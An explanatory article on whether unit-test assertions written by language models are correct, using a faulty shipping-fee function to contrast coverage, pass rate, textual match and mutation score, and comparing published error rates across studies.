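# Coverage and correctness in unit-test assertions written by language models

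## Unit tests, assertions and coverage

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program, often a single function, and checks the result. Developers keep large collections of these tests beside the program and rerun them whenever something changes. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications, cites earlier surveys in which writing tests by hand can take more than 15% of development time. Large language models, which produce text and code from a written prompt, can write a whole file of tests in seconds.

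A useful test runs the code and compares the result with the correct answer. Tools can automatically measure how much of the code the tests run, and they report it as a percentage called coverage. No tool can check as easily whether the expected answers are correct, and a test file can have very high coverage even if all of them are wrong.

### Inputs, call and assertion

A unit test supplies inputs, calls the code and makes one or more assertions. An assertion is a statement that compares what the program did with what it should have done, and the test fails if the two differ. Chu and colleagues use the term "test prefix" for the inputs and the call together. For a function `max(a, b)` that returns the larger of two numbers, the prefix might call `max(3, 7)`, and the assertion would check that the result is 7.

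An assertion is one kind of test oracle, which is anything that determines whether observed behaviour is right. A person reading the output can also serve as an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden in 1978 and defines an oracle as a partial function from what a tester did and observed to true or false. The function is partial because it need not return a result for every case. For example, an assertion about `max(3, 7)` doesn't determine whether `max(7, 3)` is right.

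Barr and colleagues compare any real oracle D with the ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. D is sound if G accepts everything that D accepts. D is complete if D accepts everything that G accepts. The assertion `max(3, 7) == 3` is neither, since it accepts a wrong result and rejects the right one. The assertion `max(3, 7) > 0` is complete but unsound, and it is loose enough to be called vacuous, because any positive number satisfies it.

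Code is a poor source for the expected value in an assertion, such as the final 7 in `max(3, 7) == 7`. It records what a developer typed, which differs from the intended behaviour when the developer misreads a requirement or forgets a case. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, give the example of a function that reports that 1900 was not a leap year. To judge that answer, a tester must already know the rule about century years. They also point out that one assertion can encode a written rule while another with identical text encodes only a model's guess. In just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed, the oracle judges results without a specification, meaning a statement of intended behaviour that is independent of the code.

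Barr and colleagues note that practitioners write test plans but seldom specifications, so the last source of information about intended behaviour is a person with informal expectations. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls the usual assumption of a single true oracle for each system unreasonable, because one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. It therefore narrows the question to whether a given test should have passed on a given version of the code, and suggests that the engineer who made the change can answer it. Researchers have other ways to establish intended behaviour, such as a second implementation that they trust.

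### One function, four outcomes

Take a shop whose specification reads: orders of 50 or more ship free, and all others cost 5 to ship. A developer writes this:

```python
def fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The comparison should have been `>=`. A customer who spends exactly 50 pays 5 and should pay nothing, while every other order gets the right fee. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the foundation syllabus of an international body that certifies software testers, describes faults like this one, where the implemented boundary is above or below the intended one. To find them, it recommends testing the boundary value and its nearest neighbour, which for whole-number orders means 50 and 49. The corrected function, with `>=`, will be the reference implementation, a version trusted to show the intended behaviour.

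ISTQB defines statement coverage as a simple ratio:

statement coverage = (statements that the tests execute ÷ executable statements in the code) × 100%

The body of `fee` has three executable statements: the `if`, `return 0` and `return 5`. A call to `fee(50)` executes the `if` and then `return 5`, because 50 is not greater than 50. That covers two of the three statements, or 67%. *FAQ and other help*, in the documentation for the Python coverage tool Coverage.py, explains that the tool also counts the `def` line, because Python executes it when it loads the file. Coverage.py would report three of four statements, or 75%. The counts below leave out the `def` line.

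Branch coverage applies the same idea to the places where a program can go one way or another:

branch coverage = (branches that the tests take ÷ all branches in the code) × 100%

The `if` condition in `fee` can be true or false, and `fee(50)` takes only the false branch, so branch coverage is 50%. ISTQB also counts unconditional steps from one point to the next as branches, but coverage tools commonly count only the forks. Full branch coverage guarantees full statement coverage, but not the reverse. Coverage.py's *Branch coverage measurement* gives the example of a function whose `if` guards a single extra line and has no `else`. One call with a true condition executes every statement but never takes the path that skips the extra line.

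Now consider three tests of the faulty `fee`, each with one assertion.

- `fee(50) == 5` passes, because 5 is what the faulty code returns. It would fail on the reference implementation, which returns 0.
- `fee(50) == 0` fails on the faulty code and would pass on the reference.
- `fee(10) == 0` fails on both, since an order of 10 costs 5 to ship under either version.

All three assertions execute the `if` and `return 5`, so each has 67% statement coverage, but they differ greatly in value. `fee(50) == 0` exposes the fault, `fee(50) == 5` has the faulty result as its expected value, and `fee(10) == 0` is a mistake unrelated to the fault.

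The scores are equal because a coverage tool records which statements run, and that depends on the code and the inputs. The expected value on the right of `==` is not an input to `fee`, and Python compares it with the result only after `fee` has returned. Changing the expected value to any other number would leave the coverage of that call the same.

The expected value can affect total coverage only by making an assertion fail, which normally ends the test and skips its later calls. When the code is faulty, a wrong expected value can therefore produce higher coverage than the correct one. For example, a single test containing `fee(50) == 0` and then `fee(60) == 0` stops at the first line when run on the faulty code, with 67% coverage. If the first expected value is changed to the incorrect 5, the test continues to `fee(60)`, which executes `return 0` and raises coverage to 100%.

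Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, sort tests into four named categories by whether each test passes or fails on the faulty code and on the reference.

| Test of `fee` | Faulty code | Reference | Outcome | Statement coverage of the faulty code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `fee(50) == 0` | fails | passes | fault-revealing | 2 of 3 |
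| `fee(50) == 5` | passes | fails | fault-enforcing | 2 of 3 |
| `fee(60) == 0` and `fee(10) == 5` | passes | passes | weak | 3 of 3 |
| `fee(10) == 0` | fails | fails | invalid | 2 of 3 |

An incorrect assertion, one that the intended behaviour would not satisfy, can make a test either fault-enforcing or invalid. Tests can also be invalid for other reasons, such as a wrong assumption about the machine they run on. A developer who has only the faulty code can fill in only the first column of results. Those results alone can't distinguish a fault-revealing test from an invalid one, since both fail, or a fault-enforcing test from a weak one, since both pass.

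The weak test has the highest coverage in the table. Its two calls, `fee(60)` and `fee(10)`, execute every statement and take both branches, so a test that made them and ignored the results would still reach 100% coverage. That test could fail only if the program crashed. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about test suites in general, which can reach full line coverage without a meaningful assertion. Adding the two correct assertions makes the test much better, since it would now fail if a developer changed the fee to 6. It still misses the fault, which appears only when the order is exactly 50. ISTQB gives division by zero as another fault of this kind, where the statement fails for only one value.

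A test can therefore miss the fault in `fee` either by never calling `fee(50)` or by asserting the wrong result for it. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) distinguishes triggering a fault from detecting it. Any call to `fee(50)` triggers the fault, but only the assertion `fee(50) == 0` detects it. When language models wrote both the program and the tests, the tests triggered faults reasonably often but detected very few, mainly because of incorrect oracles. A test that asserts `fee(50) == 5` is thus closer to the typical failure than a suite that never calls `fee(50)`.

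The mutation score, unlike coverage, depends on the assertions. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small artificial fault, such as a changed constant. A test "kills" a mutant if it fails when run on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed by at least one test. The score is based on the assumption that the original program is correct. Changing `>` to `>=` in the faulty `fee`, for example, produces the correct program, but `fee(50) == 5` fails on it and so counts as killing a mutant.

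### Coverage as a stand-in for finding bugs

People want tests to find bugs, but they cannot count how many unknown bugs a test suite would find. They therefore use proxy metrics, which are measurable quantities used in place of the goal. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes coverage and mutation score as widely used proxy metrics.

The case for coverage is mostly practical. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020), writing on Google's testing blog, recommend it as an objective industry standard that applies to every product, takes little human effort and has tools for most languages. A coverage tool needs only the code and the tests, so a team can use it on a program that has no specification. But because the tool has no information about what the code is for, it can't determine whether `fee(50)` should be 5 or 0.

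Arguelles and colleagues call coverage "lossy and indirect", and say it guarantees only that a test executed the lines, not that it tested them correctly. They recommend mutation testing to find out whether tests assert enough. They trust a low coverage figure far more than a high one, because code that no test runs has not been checked by any test. Google's guidelines call 60% acceptable, 75% commendable and 90% exemplary, but the three engineers warn that pressure to hit a coverage target "almost never yields the desired outcome".

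Coverage misses required code that was never written, even when it is used only to find what remains unchecked. Suppose the shop had also promised free shipping to members and the developer forgot to implement it. The missing rule has no statements to report as unexecuted, so a suite could reach 100% coverage without anyone noticing. ISTQB calls such errors defects of omission.

Goodhart's law is the principle that optimising a proxy tends to make it a worse guide to the goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) illustrates this for machine learning, where a system is trained to increase a numerical reward. The proxy reward and the true reward rise together at first, but then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. A test generator that optimises for coverage could in principle fail in the same way, because a test that enforces a fault adds as much to coverage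 as a correct one.

### Generators that record what the code does

Programs that write unit tests are older than language models. One of the best known is EvoSuite, which works on Java code. It searches for a set of tests that satisfies a coverage criterion, by default branch coverage, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly varies a population of candidate suites and favours those that cover more. It then discards tests that contribute no coverage and adds assertions. Since it has no specification, it takes the expected values from the program's own behaviour. Given a Java version of the faulty `fee` and the input 50, it could only assert 5, the value the faulty code returns.

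Randoop builds sequences of method calls semi-randomly and writes two kinds of test. Its regression tests "assert the current behavior of the code under test", according to the manual for Randoop (2024). One example creates an empty set, checks whether it contains the number 100, and records "false" as the expected answer. Its error-revealing tests check contracts that should hold for any Java object, such as that an object equals itself. One such test exposed a real error in OpenJDK, a standard implementation of Java. No such contract covers shipping fees, so Randoop would write a regression test that records the faulty result of `fee(50)` as the expected one.

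Recording current behaviour makes sense for regression testing, which these tools were designed for. Regression tests check that later changes have not altered behaviour already assumed to be correct. If `fee` is correct today, a test that records its output will fail if a later change breaks it. Mughal and Bilal note that an oracle based on the code catches later changes but misses bugs already present. With the faulty `fee`, the assertion `fee(50) == 5` passes as long as the fault remains and fails when someone corrects it. As Charoosaei and colleagues point out, the developer must then work out whether the fix broke something or the test was wrong all along.

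EvoSuite's designers expected a person to read the suggested assertions and correct any that recorded a fault. *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments on this approach, with 97 participants in all. Participants received Java classes with planted faults and wrote tests either by hand or with EvoSuite's help. They also received documentation good enough to serve as a specification, so those using EvoSuite could check the assertions it generated. The tool raised coverage by up to 300% but produced no measurable improvement in the number of bugs people found. Most participants in the first experiment came from a university computer science department, and the classes were small enough to test in about an hour, so the result may not carry over to experienced teams working on large systems.

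A language model can use more information than EvoSuite did, including comments, documentation and function names. Given a comment above `fee` that orders of 50 or more ship free, it has a fair chance of writing `fee(50) == 0`. Without such a comment, the main description of the behaviour is the code itself. Charoosaei and colleagues note that a model may then infer its assertions from what the code currently does, much as the older tools did by design.

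## Measuring whether an assertion is correct

To find out how often a model's assertions are wrong, a researcher has to compare them with something other than the code under test. The measurement has five steps.

1. Choose an authority on intended behaviour. This is whatever settles an argument about what the program should do, such as a specification or a trusted second version.
2. Choose the unit to count: single assertions, whole tests or whole suites.
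3. Run each unit on the code under test and, if the authority is a program, on that program too.
4. Classify each unit by its results, for instance into the four outcomes in the `fee` table.
5. Report the counts, including the units that never ran.

The authority and the unit can each move the final percentage by 20 points or more, even if the assertions stay exactly the same.

### Choosing the authority

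Mughal and Bilal sorted their 83 studies by the source of each oracle's authority, meaning what one would cite to justify a pass or a fail. The main source was a written description of intended behaviour in 35 studies, the code or its existing tests in 17, and the model's own knowledge in another 17. It was criteria from a person in 7, a separate implementation in 5, and an earlier version of the program in 2. No study relied mainly on the seventh category, general signs of failure such as crashes. Mughal and Bilal propose that the kind of source limits how far an oracle can be trusted, but they present this as a conceptual claim, without error rates to support it. A defective specification can be less reliable than a well-tested reference implementation.

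To judge whether a generated assertion is correct, an evaluator needs a source for the expected value, which should be different from the one the model used. If a model copies its expected value from the code, and the evaluator then runs the assertion on the same code, the assertion will pass whether or not the code is right.

| Authority | An assertion counts as correct if | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
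| Code under test | it passes on that code | Assertions that record a fault count as correct, and those that reveal it count as wrong |
| Reference implementation | it passes on the trusted version | The reference may have faults, or may be only one of several acceptable versions |
| Faulty and fixed versions | it passes on the fixed version | The pair is informative about one repaired fault, and others may remain |
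| Specification | it follows from the text | Gaps and ambiguities leave some assertions undecided |
| Developer's assertion, as text | it has the same wording | Equivalent assertions in other words count as wrong |
| Human judgement | a reviewer accepts it | Reviewers miss errors and disagree |

The pass rate is the share of assertions that pass when run on the code under test. It requires only the code and the assertions, and it measures correctness well enough if the code is right. But with the faulty `fee`, it counts the wrong assertion `fee(50) == 5` as correct and the right one, `fee(50) == 0`, as wrong. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) tested four language models and found them more likely to write oracles that capture what the program does than what it should do.

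Some tools make the same assumption when generating assertions, that the function under test has no bugs. ChatAssert, for example, runs its assertions and repairs those that produce errors. In *Agent-Based Test Assertion Generation via Diverse Perspective Aggregation*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared ChatAssert with their own later tool, AssertMate, and switched off ChatAssert's repair step because it relies on this assumption. They also tried AssertMate on 2,203 test prefixes from EvoSuite, but reported no pass rate for them because they had no valid expected outputs to compare with.

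Checking assertions against a reference implementation removes the circularity if the implementation is correct. HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 small Python problems, includes a reference solution for each. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) compared those solutions with newly written ones and found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases such as empty lists, and three were too slow. One, a date checker, rejected 12-31-1999, so a correct assertion that this date is valid would have failed. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) dropped two of 542 problems from extended versions of HumanEval and a similar benchmark because their reference solutions failed the benchmarks' own hidden tests.

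An assertion can pass on a faultless reference and still be wrong, because other programs may also satisfy the specification. The shop's specification requires free shipping at 50, so `fee` may return either `0` or `0.0`. The assertion `str(fee(50)) == "0"` converts the result to text before comparing, so it passes on the reference, which returns `0`, and fails on a version that returns `0.0`. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 sources, gives the example of sorting records that share a key. If the requirement leaves their order open, a test that expects one particular order will reject acceptable programs.

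They suggest running each test suite on two pools of programs, one correct and one faulty, and reporting two numbers:

RejectLegal = correct programs on which the suite fails ÷ all correct programs

DetectFault = faulty programs on which the suite fails ÷ all faulty programs

If shipping an order of 10 should cost 5, the assertion `fee(10) == 0` is wrong, and a suite that contains it fails on every version of `fee` that gets that case right. If all the programs in both pools get it right, the suite scores 100% on DetectFault because it rejects every faulty program, but it also scores 100% on RejectLegal because it rejects every correct one. Liang and colleagues recommend using the two metrics together but offer no measurements for them, and someone still has to establish which programs belong in which pool.

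Collections of real bugs provide something similar on a small scale by pairing a faulty version of a program with the version developers fixed. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) uses such pairs from recent GitHub projects. In one, from the Java library Jsoup, a constructor that should have made an independent copy of an object failed to make a deep copy. A good assertion fails on the faulty version and passes on the fixed one. Unlike a reference alone, the pair shows whether the assertion detects a fault that developers really introduced. But the fixed version is no more trustworthy than any other reference. If it contains a second, unnoticed fault, an assertion that expects the resulting behavior will pass on both versions and count as correct.

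A specification can settle which behaviour is correct when two programs behave differently. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) had five language models write test oracles for ten real bugs from a Java library, using written requirements and no source code. Ma then scored the oracles against both the requirements and the system under test. They matched the requirements more closely than they matched the program, as one would hope. However, ten bugs is a small sample, and Ma wrote the requirements by examining how each fix had changed the code. The requirements therefore focused on the disputed behaviour, which an ordinary requirements document might not mention.

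A specification's origin matters as much as its content. Liang and colleagues point out that if a model writes a function's documentation from buggy code, assertions based on that documentation still derive from the code. *SciCode-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of a scientific programming benchmark, fixed problems in which valid solutions failed because the official answer was wrong, the allowed rounding error was too small, or the task left out a numerical convention that the checker required.

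Human judgement can cover cases that no document or program can settle. Mughal and Bilal count 19 studies that assessed oracles by manual inspection. However, one person's judgement alone is unreliable. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found that programmers judge these assertions poorly and are too confident in their judgements. Liang and colleagues advise recording how often assessors disagree.

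### Matching a developer's assertion

Much of the research scores assertions without running them. Researchers delete an assertion from a developer-written test, ask a model to replace it, and compare the model's text with the original. The score may be the share of exact matches or a measure of partial overlap such as BLEU, a machine-translation metric that counts short runs of shared words.

*Assessing Evaluation Metrics for Neural Test Oracle Generation* (Shin, Hemmati and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a correct assertion that scored poorly on textual similarity. A developer had written an `assertNull` check, with an error message attached, to confirm that a variable called `in` was null. ChatGPT produced `assertEquals(null, in)`, which checks the same thing, but it received a BLEU score of only 0.21 out of 1. Textual similarity can just as easily overrate a wrong assertion, because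 `assertEquals` and `assertNotEquals` differ by three letters but have opposite meanings.

Shin and colleagues compared five text scores with the change in coverage and mutation score when a generated assertion replaced the developer's. They tested four generators on 13 Java projects. The strongest correlation had a magnitude of 0.39, which they class as weak. Exact-match rates also depended heavily on the data. One generator, TOGA, had a published accuracy of 69% but scored under 10% in their experiment. They suspect that tests from the same project appeared in both the training and the evaluation data in earlier experiments, which would have made the answers easier to guess.

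*Beyond the Exact Match* (van der Giessen, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft, estimates more directly what exact matching misses. Van der Giessen had an open-weight model rewrite the assertions in 177 Java tests and checked which mutants each version killed. In 93 tests, the model's assertions killed exactly the same mutants as the developer's, but in 41 of those tests the wording differed. Exact matching would therefore count only 52 of the 177 as correct (29%), compared with 53% if the criterion is killing the same mutants. Typical rewrites dropped an error message, changed the order of the assertions, or replaced `assertTrue(a.equals(b))` with `assertEquals(a, b)`.

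The 53% figure is somewhat too high, because in four cases from one project the model replaced a full web address with a shorter relative one, which is a different check but killed the same mutants. The thesis also kept only those of its 1,156 initial tests whose generated assertions compiled and passed, among other conditions, so its results do not show how often the model was wrong. Assertions that differed more in text tended to overlap less in the mutants they killed. The correlation was about −0.69, much stronger than Shin and colleagues' figure, though the two studies measured different things.

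A perfect textual match is also limited as a measure because the developer's own assertion may be wrong or too loose. Chu and colleagues note that matching a reference assertion does not establish correctness. A match also does not establish that the assertion finds bugs. In *AsserT5*, Primbs, Fein and Fraser (2025) trained a model whose output matched developers' assertions exactly in up to 59.5% of cases. They then tried it on 138 real bugs that an assertion could expose, counting a success only if the assertion passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one. It succeeded on 33, or 24%. The two percentages come from different collections of code, so the change of metric doesn't explain the whole gap, but the exact-match rate would have been a very poor forecast of the share of bugs detected.

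### Choosing what to count

Most tests contain several assertions. In *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?* (2025), Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues collected 13,866 developer-written assertions from 135 Java projects, and 37.5% of the tests had four or more. If a model gets each assertion right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a test with four assertions is entirely right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The per-test figure matters more to a team that must accept or reject whole tests, because a single wrong assertion makes the test fail on correct code.

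Counting whole tests also hides information, because a test normally stops at its first failure. For example, if a test asserts `fee(10) == 0` and then `fee(50) == 0`, and the first assertion fails on both the faulty code and the reference, the test counts as invalid even if the second assertion would have revealed the fault. It would be a mistake to count the unreached assertion as wrong, or to omit it without saying so. Wang, Han and colleagues avoid the problem by putting each generated assertion in its own test, with the same prefix. They also give every tool the same number of attempts, so that a tool can't look better or worse merely by writing more.

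Some assertions don't compile, meaning that Java rejects them before anything runs. Wang, Han and colleagues keep these in the denominator and report compilation, passing and bug detection separately. The fourth column below uses their figures to calculate what the result would have been if they had left these assertions out. The other percentages are their averages over five runs.

| Tool | Compiled | Passed, of all assertions | Passed, of those that compiled | Bugs detected |
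| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AssertMate | 76.8% | 60.1% | 78% | 46.3% |
| ChatAssert, without repair | 50.2% | 39.8% | 79% | 37.3% |
| EditAS | 18.1% | 17.7% | 98% | 0% |
| TOGLL | 12.1% | 11.8% | 98% | 0% |
| RetriGen | 21.6% | 6.4% | 30% | 0% |

AssertMate's pass rate is 20 points higher than ChatAssert's across all assertions, but about one point lower across those that compile. Its advantage comes almost entirely from writing more code that compiles, which is valuable but doesn't mean it predicts the right answer better. Counting only assertions that compile would also move EditAS and TOGLL from near the bottom of the table to the top, with 98% each, even though they detected no bugs.

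In Python, small mechanical mistakes have a similar effect. In *MultiFileTest*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) asked eleven models to write tests for multi-file projects. If a project's test suite wouldn't run, all its tests scored zero. A suite could also run but fail repeatedly for one trivial reason, such as a missing import that many tests needed. Doctoral students then repaired only these mechanical errors, changing an average of two to six lines per project and leaving the assertions alone. For Python, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of correct tests rose from 64% to 92%, moving it ahead of Gemini 3.0 Pro, which rose from 77% to 90%. For Java, the small model CodeQwen1.5 rose from 0% to 60%.

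A developer who wants to use the file without changes needs the score before repair. The score after repair is a better estimate of how well a model predicts expected values, because a missing import doesn't affect whether `fee(50)` should be 0.

Runtime errors need a separate rule. If a test crashes while setting up its inputs, the assertion never runs, so the crash is no evidence about the expected value. If the crash happens only on the faulty version, the test does expose the fault, but it would have done so without an assertion. For this reason, *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* leaves out bugs that raise unwanted exceptions. Wang, Han and colleagues likewise keep only bugs whose tests fail at an assertion. That left 112 of the 834 bugs in Defects4J, a standard collection from Java projects. Primbs and colleagues used their own selection and kept 138 bugs from the same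 collection. AssertMate's 46% and AsserT5's 24% therefore have different denominators and can't be compared directly. An exception can also be the intended behaviour, for instance when a function should reject a negative order total, and then a test that expects the exception should be counted.

Liang and colleagues recommend reporting how many tests a model attempted, how many ran, how many the tool accepted and how many it finally kept. Terms such as "false positive" also need defining. It would naturally mean a test that fails on a correct program, but they found a benchmark that uses the term for a faulty program that passes.

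### Correct assertions that check very little

A vacuous assertion can still be correct. The assertion `fee(50) >= 0` is correct because shipping is never negative, but it also passes on the faulty code and on a version that charges 500. A model could score 100% on correctness by writing only assertions like this, so strength, the ability to fail when the program is wrong, must be measured separately.

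Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies. Of these, 38 reported weak or missing assertions, and 11 reported assertions so strict that they rejected correct behaviour. The reviewers warn that how often researchers report a problem may differ from how often it occurs. Evaluation methods may contribute to the difference. Of the 83 studies, 52 assessed oracles against a known oracle, and only 13 used mutants to check whether the oracles caught faults.

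Mutants measure the strength of assertions reasonably well, but only after the researcher has dealt with correctness. Molinelli and colleagues use agreement with the developer's assertion as a proxy for correctness and the mutation score as a proxy for error detection. The models' assertions averaged a mutation score of 43%, against 45% for the developers'. Before calculating the models' score, however, the researchers removed every generated assertion that failed on the existing code, because if a test already fails, its failure on a mutant doesn't show that it detected the mutant. The 43% therefore measures the strength of only the assertions that passed, and doesn't show that the models were right almost as often as the developers.

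### An audit of 100 assertions

Suppose a model writes 100 assertions for a program with one known fault. An auditor puts each assertion in its own test and runs the test on both the code under test and a reference implementation.

| Passes on | Assertions | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both versions | 60 | weak |
| Only the code under test | 12 | fault-enforcing |
| Only the reference | 8 | fault-revealing |
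| Neither | 20 | invalid |

The pass rate is (60 + 12) ÷ 100, or 72%. Correctness, judged by the reference, is (60 + 8) ÷ 100, or 68%. The pass rate misclassifies 20 assertions. It includes 12 incorrect assertions that match the faulty behavior and leaves out 8 correct ones that expose the fault. These errors mostly cancel in the totals, so the pass rate can't replace the reference even though the two percentages are close.

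The 68% also depends on the counting rules. Suppose 10 of the 20 invalid assertions didn't compile and another 5 never ran because the program crashed first. Leaving out the 10 raises correctness to 68 of 90, or 76%, and leaving out all 15 raises it to 80%. The figure can also change if we count tests instead of assertions. Suppose the 100 assertions were in 25 tests of four, and a test counted as correct only if all four of its assertions were. If the 32 incorrect assertions filled 8 tests, 17 of the 25 tests would be correct, which is still 68%. If every test had at least one incorrect assertion, the figure would be zero.

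None of these percentages measures how strong the assertions are. If 25 of the 60 assertions that pass on both versions were as loose as `fee(50) >= 0`, correctness would still be 68%, but only 43 of the 100 assertions would be both correct and capable of catching many bugs.

A team without a reference sees only that 72 assertions pass and 28 fail, so the obvious response is to delete the 28. Of the 72 that remain, 60 are correct, which raises the suite's correctness by 15 points to 83%. But the deletion also removes all 8 assertions that reveal the fault, because they fail on the faulty code. The 12 fault-enforcing assertions all remain, and their share of the suite rises from 12% to 17%.

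## How often generated assertions are wrong

### ChatGPT and the missed statements

An early study that counted wrong assertions alongside coverage used ChatGPT, at a time when it ran on GPT-3.5. Bhatia, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Unit Test Generation using Generative AI*, took Python modules from public projects and asked ChatGPT for tests that covered the edge cases. They ran the tests, listed the statements that no test had executed, and sent ChatGPT the list with a request for better coverage. They repeated this until coverage stopped rising, which typically took four rounds. Only then did they check the assertions. These are the results for modules of 100 to 300 lines:

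| Kind of module | Statement coverage, round 1 | Statement coverage, round 5 | Incorrect assertions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scripts without functions | 56.8% | 56.8% | 57.8% |
| Built from functions | 63.6% | 90.5% | 39.4% |
| Built from classes | 72.5% | 87.7% | 27.7% |

For modules built from functions, ChatGPT's tests ended up executing nine in ten statements, but about two in five of their assertions were wrong. The row for scripts is the least reliable because the sample had only six scripts of that length, and ChatGPT rewrote the scripts into functions before testing them, so its assertions tested the rewritten code.

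Bhatia and colleagues counted an assertion as incorrect if it failed when run on the module. They argued that well-established public projects must already have been thoroughly tested, so a failure meant that the assertion was wrong, not the code. Using the pass rate on the code under test to measure correctness is easiest to defend in a case like this, because real bugs would have to be very common to explain a 39% failure rate.

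Crashes are a bigger complication. Among the failures, 19% for function-based modules and 25% for class-based ones were runtime errors, in which the program stopped before the assertion could check the result. If we count only failures where the asserted condition was false, the error rates fall to roughly 31% and 20%, respectively.

Bhatia and colleagues' experiment can't confirm their concern that the pressure for coverage made the assertions worse, because they have no error rate for the tests from the first round. High coverage coincided with many wrong assertions, but ChatGPT might have been wrong just as often before anyone mentioned missed statements. The three rows don't show a simple relationship either, since the scripts gained no coverage and had the most errors. A proper test would compare the assertions from round 1 with those added later. Even then, the pressure might not be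 the cause of a higher error rate in the later tests, because statements missed in the first round are often in unusual branches, where the right answer is harder to work out.

### Newer models on working code

In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-Coder-30B. They picked 895 complex Java functions from public code and had each model write a test file for each function in four ways. In the simplest, the model saw the function and wrote the tests. In another, it planned the tests first. A third added one revision after the model learned which mutants its tests had missed. The last used Panta, a tool that repeatedly generates and repairs tests. This produced 14,320 test files.

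Of these files, 72.1% compiled, ran and passed. Another 19.7% failed to compile or run successfully, 7.5% were placeholders that Panta produced in place of a test, and 0.7% fitted no category. A wrong assertion caused the failure in 623 files, or 4.4% of the total.

The paper's abstract states that 15.6% of test failures involve incorrect assertions, but that figure is a share of all 3,991 files that the researchers excluded, including the placeholders. Readers who miss this can easily arrive at a different number, 3%, by multiplying the 15.6% by the 19.7% that the abstract also gives.

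The 4.4% figure is a little low because it counts Panta's files in the total. None of the 623 files came from Panta, whose failures were almost all placeholders. Without Panta, the share is 5.8%. If we also leave out files that crashed, timed out or didn't compile, keeping only those with a verdict on their assertions, it is 7.4%.

Some of the large apparent improvement from ChatGPT's 39% to any of these figures is surely real, but how much is hard to determine because the two studies counted different things.

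- Bhatia and colleagues counted assertions, while Shi and colleagues counted whole files. One wrong assertion is enough to make a file wrong, so this difference works against the newer models.
- Bhatia and colleagues treated crashes as incorrect assertions. Shi and colleagues put 707 files with uncaught exceptions in a category of their own, and adding them would raise 4.4% to 9.3%.
- ChatGPT had to test whole Python modules that belonged to larger projects. The newer models tested single Java functions, typically about 35 lines long, which the researchers had packaged to run alone.

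*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* measured errors per assertion and counted compilation failures separately. It took test prefixes written by EvoSuite for 24 Java projects and asked four models, all older than those in the blind-spot experiment, to write one assertion for each prefix. It treated the code as correct, so an assertion that compiled but failed counted as wrong. When the prompt included the documentation and the whole class, 94% of GPT-4o-mini's assertions compiled and 77% passed, so about 18% of those that compiled were wrong. The same calculation gives 14% for DeepSeek V3, 27% for Codestral and 28% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

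GPT-4o-mini's pass rate was 12 points lower, at 65%, when the prompt left out the surrounding code and contained only the method and the test prefix. Molinelli and colleagues found no comparable benefit from adding the surrounding class when they asked ten other models to reproduce developers' assertions. The results may be compatible, because their shortest prompt already included the source of every method that the test called, and a model can't predict what a method returns if that depends on another method missing from the prompt.

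Error rates per suite are much higher. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) needed 100 Java programs for which a model could write a fully passing suite. With Claude 4.6 Sonnet, this took 180 programs, so 44% of its suites had at least one failure. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it took 323 programs in Java and 2,155 in Python. Across the models, 61% of the rejected suites compiled but failed when run, mostly because the model got an edge case wrong. The rest had structural errors, such as importing a testing tool that doesn't exist.

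Small error rates add up across the tests in a suite, as they do across the assertions in a test. The suites that passed averaged about 13 tests. If each test has an independent 4.5% chance of failing, 45% of suites of that size will have at least one failing test.

| Study | What it counted | What made it wrong | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bhatia and colleagues | assertions | failed or crashed on the module | 28–58% |
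| *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* | assertions that compiled | failed on the correct code | 14–28% |
| Shi and colleagues | test files | an assertion failed on the function | 4.4% |
| Haroon and colleagues, Claude 4.6 Sonnet in Java | whole suites | any test failed, or the suite didn't compile | 44% |

### What the passing files left unchecked

A file with no wrong assertions may still check very little, and most of the work by Shi and colleagues concerns the files that passed. They listed the inputs, branches and results that tests of each function should cover, then measured how many the tests covered.

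The analysis used each parameter's type to decide which inputs to look for. An object can be null, meaning absent, while a list or a piece of text can be empty and a number can be negative. The tests tried null in 34.8% of the cases where it was possible, an empty value in 38.8% and a negative number in 23.8%. For true-or-false parameters, they tried each of the two values in about 93% of cases. Some of the missing inputs may not matter, since a function's callers might never pass it null. The analysis also couldn't determine the value of 29% of the arguments in the tests, so the true figures may be higher. Prompting GPT-5.4 to plan the tests before writing them raised the share of cases where it tried null from 33% to 66%.

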